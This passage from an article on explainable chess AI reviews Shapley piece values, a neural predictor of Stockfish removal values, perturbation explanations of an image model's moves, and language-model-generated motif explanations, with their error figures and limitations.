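Spinnato lists several pitfalls. A piece's Shapley value is an average over many boards, so it doesn't predict what would happen if the piece were removed from this one. It isn't a guide to choosing a move either, because many of those boards can't be reached from the position. The method also can't assign a value to a king, even in a position from a game between Denis Khismatullin and Pavel Eljanov where the best move is a quiet king move.

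The method is also slow. Spinnato puts the practical limit at about 14 pieces besides the kings, at which point the calculation takes around five minutes on a laptop. Most middlegame positions have more pieces than that. To save time, Spinnato proposes removing pieces in groups. No study has yet tested whether these explanations help people learn chess.

### Learning to predict a piece's value

In *PAWN*, Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to predict how removing a piece would change Stockfish's evaluation, so that a program doesn't need a new search for every piece. They took positions from grandmaster games, removed each piece in turn, and had Stockfish 17 search the position with and without the piece to a depth of 20 half-moves. One dataset has about 12.3 million piece values from classical games played in 2023, and the other has 11.7 million from Magnus Carlsen's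 games. About 1% of the values are missing, some because removing the piece left an illegal position.

The simpler networks received only the piece's type, colour and square. The larger ones also received a summary of the whole board in 512 numbers. The table gives the average error in centipawns on games the networks hadn't seen:

| Dataset | Piece and square only | With the whole board |
|---|---|---|
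| Classical games from 2023 | 78.0 | 65.5 |
| Carlsen's games | 83.2 | 72.7 |

Using the whole board as input to a larger network reduced the error by 16% and 13%. Making the simpler network bigger didn't help. For Black's bishop on g7, the simpler network always predicts −539. The larger one predicted −453 in a position where White's pawns block the bishop's diagonal and −950 in one where the bishop helps an attack.

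An error of 65 centipawns is still large. Tang and colleagues describe it as 0.65 pawns, but the typical pawn in their data is worth about 154 centipawns, so the error is closer to 0.43 of a pawn. Almost 59% of the values in the dataset belong to pawns, for which an error of this size matters most. The board summary also leaves out whose turn it is, which can decide whether a piece is about to be lost.

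The researchers then took the median value of each kind of piece and divided it by the pawn's:

| Method | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners' values | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| AlphaZero, from piece counts | 1 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Stockfish 17, by removal | 1 | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.77 | 5.14 |

Knights and bishops have their usual values, but a queen is worth barely more than five pawns. Tang and colleagues suspect the queen's value is so low because, since version 15.1, Stockfish has tied its scores to the chance of winning. A player who is down a knight is usually losing already, so being down a queen instead can't lower that chance much further.

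The scores themselves must grow more slowly as an advantage gets bigger, because a change of unit alone would multiply the pawn's value by the same number as every other score and leave the ratios the same. If so, a removal value depends heavily on who was ahead before the removal, and averaging it over games isn't a good way to find what a queen is worth.

In *PAWN*, Tang and colleagues present their definition of piece value as Spinnato's, but the two definitions differ. Tang and colleagues remove one piece from the full board, while Spinnato averages over boards with many pieces missing. In the ending with two rooks, their method gives each rook a value of 0, while Spinnato's gives 0.25. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their version ignores how pieces affect each other's value.

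### From scores to moves and reasons

Removing pieces can also help explain a choice of move. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to mark the next move on a picture of a chessboard. They removed one piece at a time and measured how much the model's confidence in its move fell.

In one puzzle, the model found a rook sacrifice that forces checkmate in three moves. Its confidence depended on the queen, bishop and pawn needed for the later mate. The researchers then added a white bishop on c3, which made an immediate queen mate on h8 possible, and the model switched to that move. Its confidence in the new move depended most on the added bishop, which protects the queen, and on a black pawn that blocks the king's escape. If either were missing, the queen move would not be mate.

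This explanation can be confirmed from the rules of chess, but there is no correct value to compare with a rook's 0.32. The researchers also tested thousands of other single-piece changes. When the best move stayed the same, the image model's move also stayed the same 82.3% of the time. When the best move changed, the model found the new one 39.5% of the time, compared with 6.7% for copying the move from the most similar training position.

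Press and Golubev try to give reasons for an evaluation, which piece values don't provide. In their method, BinProp, a language model writes short programs that test for a motif, such as a dangerous passed pawn. The method keeps a motif if it is more common in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones and doesn't overlap too much with a better motif. To explain a move, it looks for motifs that tend to appear after that move but not after a weaker alternative.

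Each explanation's score measured how well its motifs separated good from bad positions that the model hadn't seen. The best language model scored 0.296 with BinProp and 0.031 when asked directly for an explanation. Fifteen titled players preferred BinProp's explanations in 59.9% of 232 comparisons, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the preference could be due to chance.

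Press and Golubev also used sets of ten motifs in linear models of Stockfish's score, much like the surrogates in the 2023 study. Models built from sets that scored higher as explanations more often matched Stockfish's choice of the better continuation. Such motifs could replace the 13 classical terms in a new concept attribution. However, BinProp uses engine scores to help select the motifs, so they might bias the comparison towards the network, as the classical terms biased it towards the hand-written formula.
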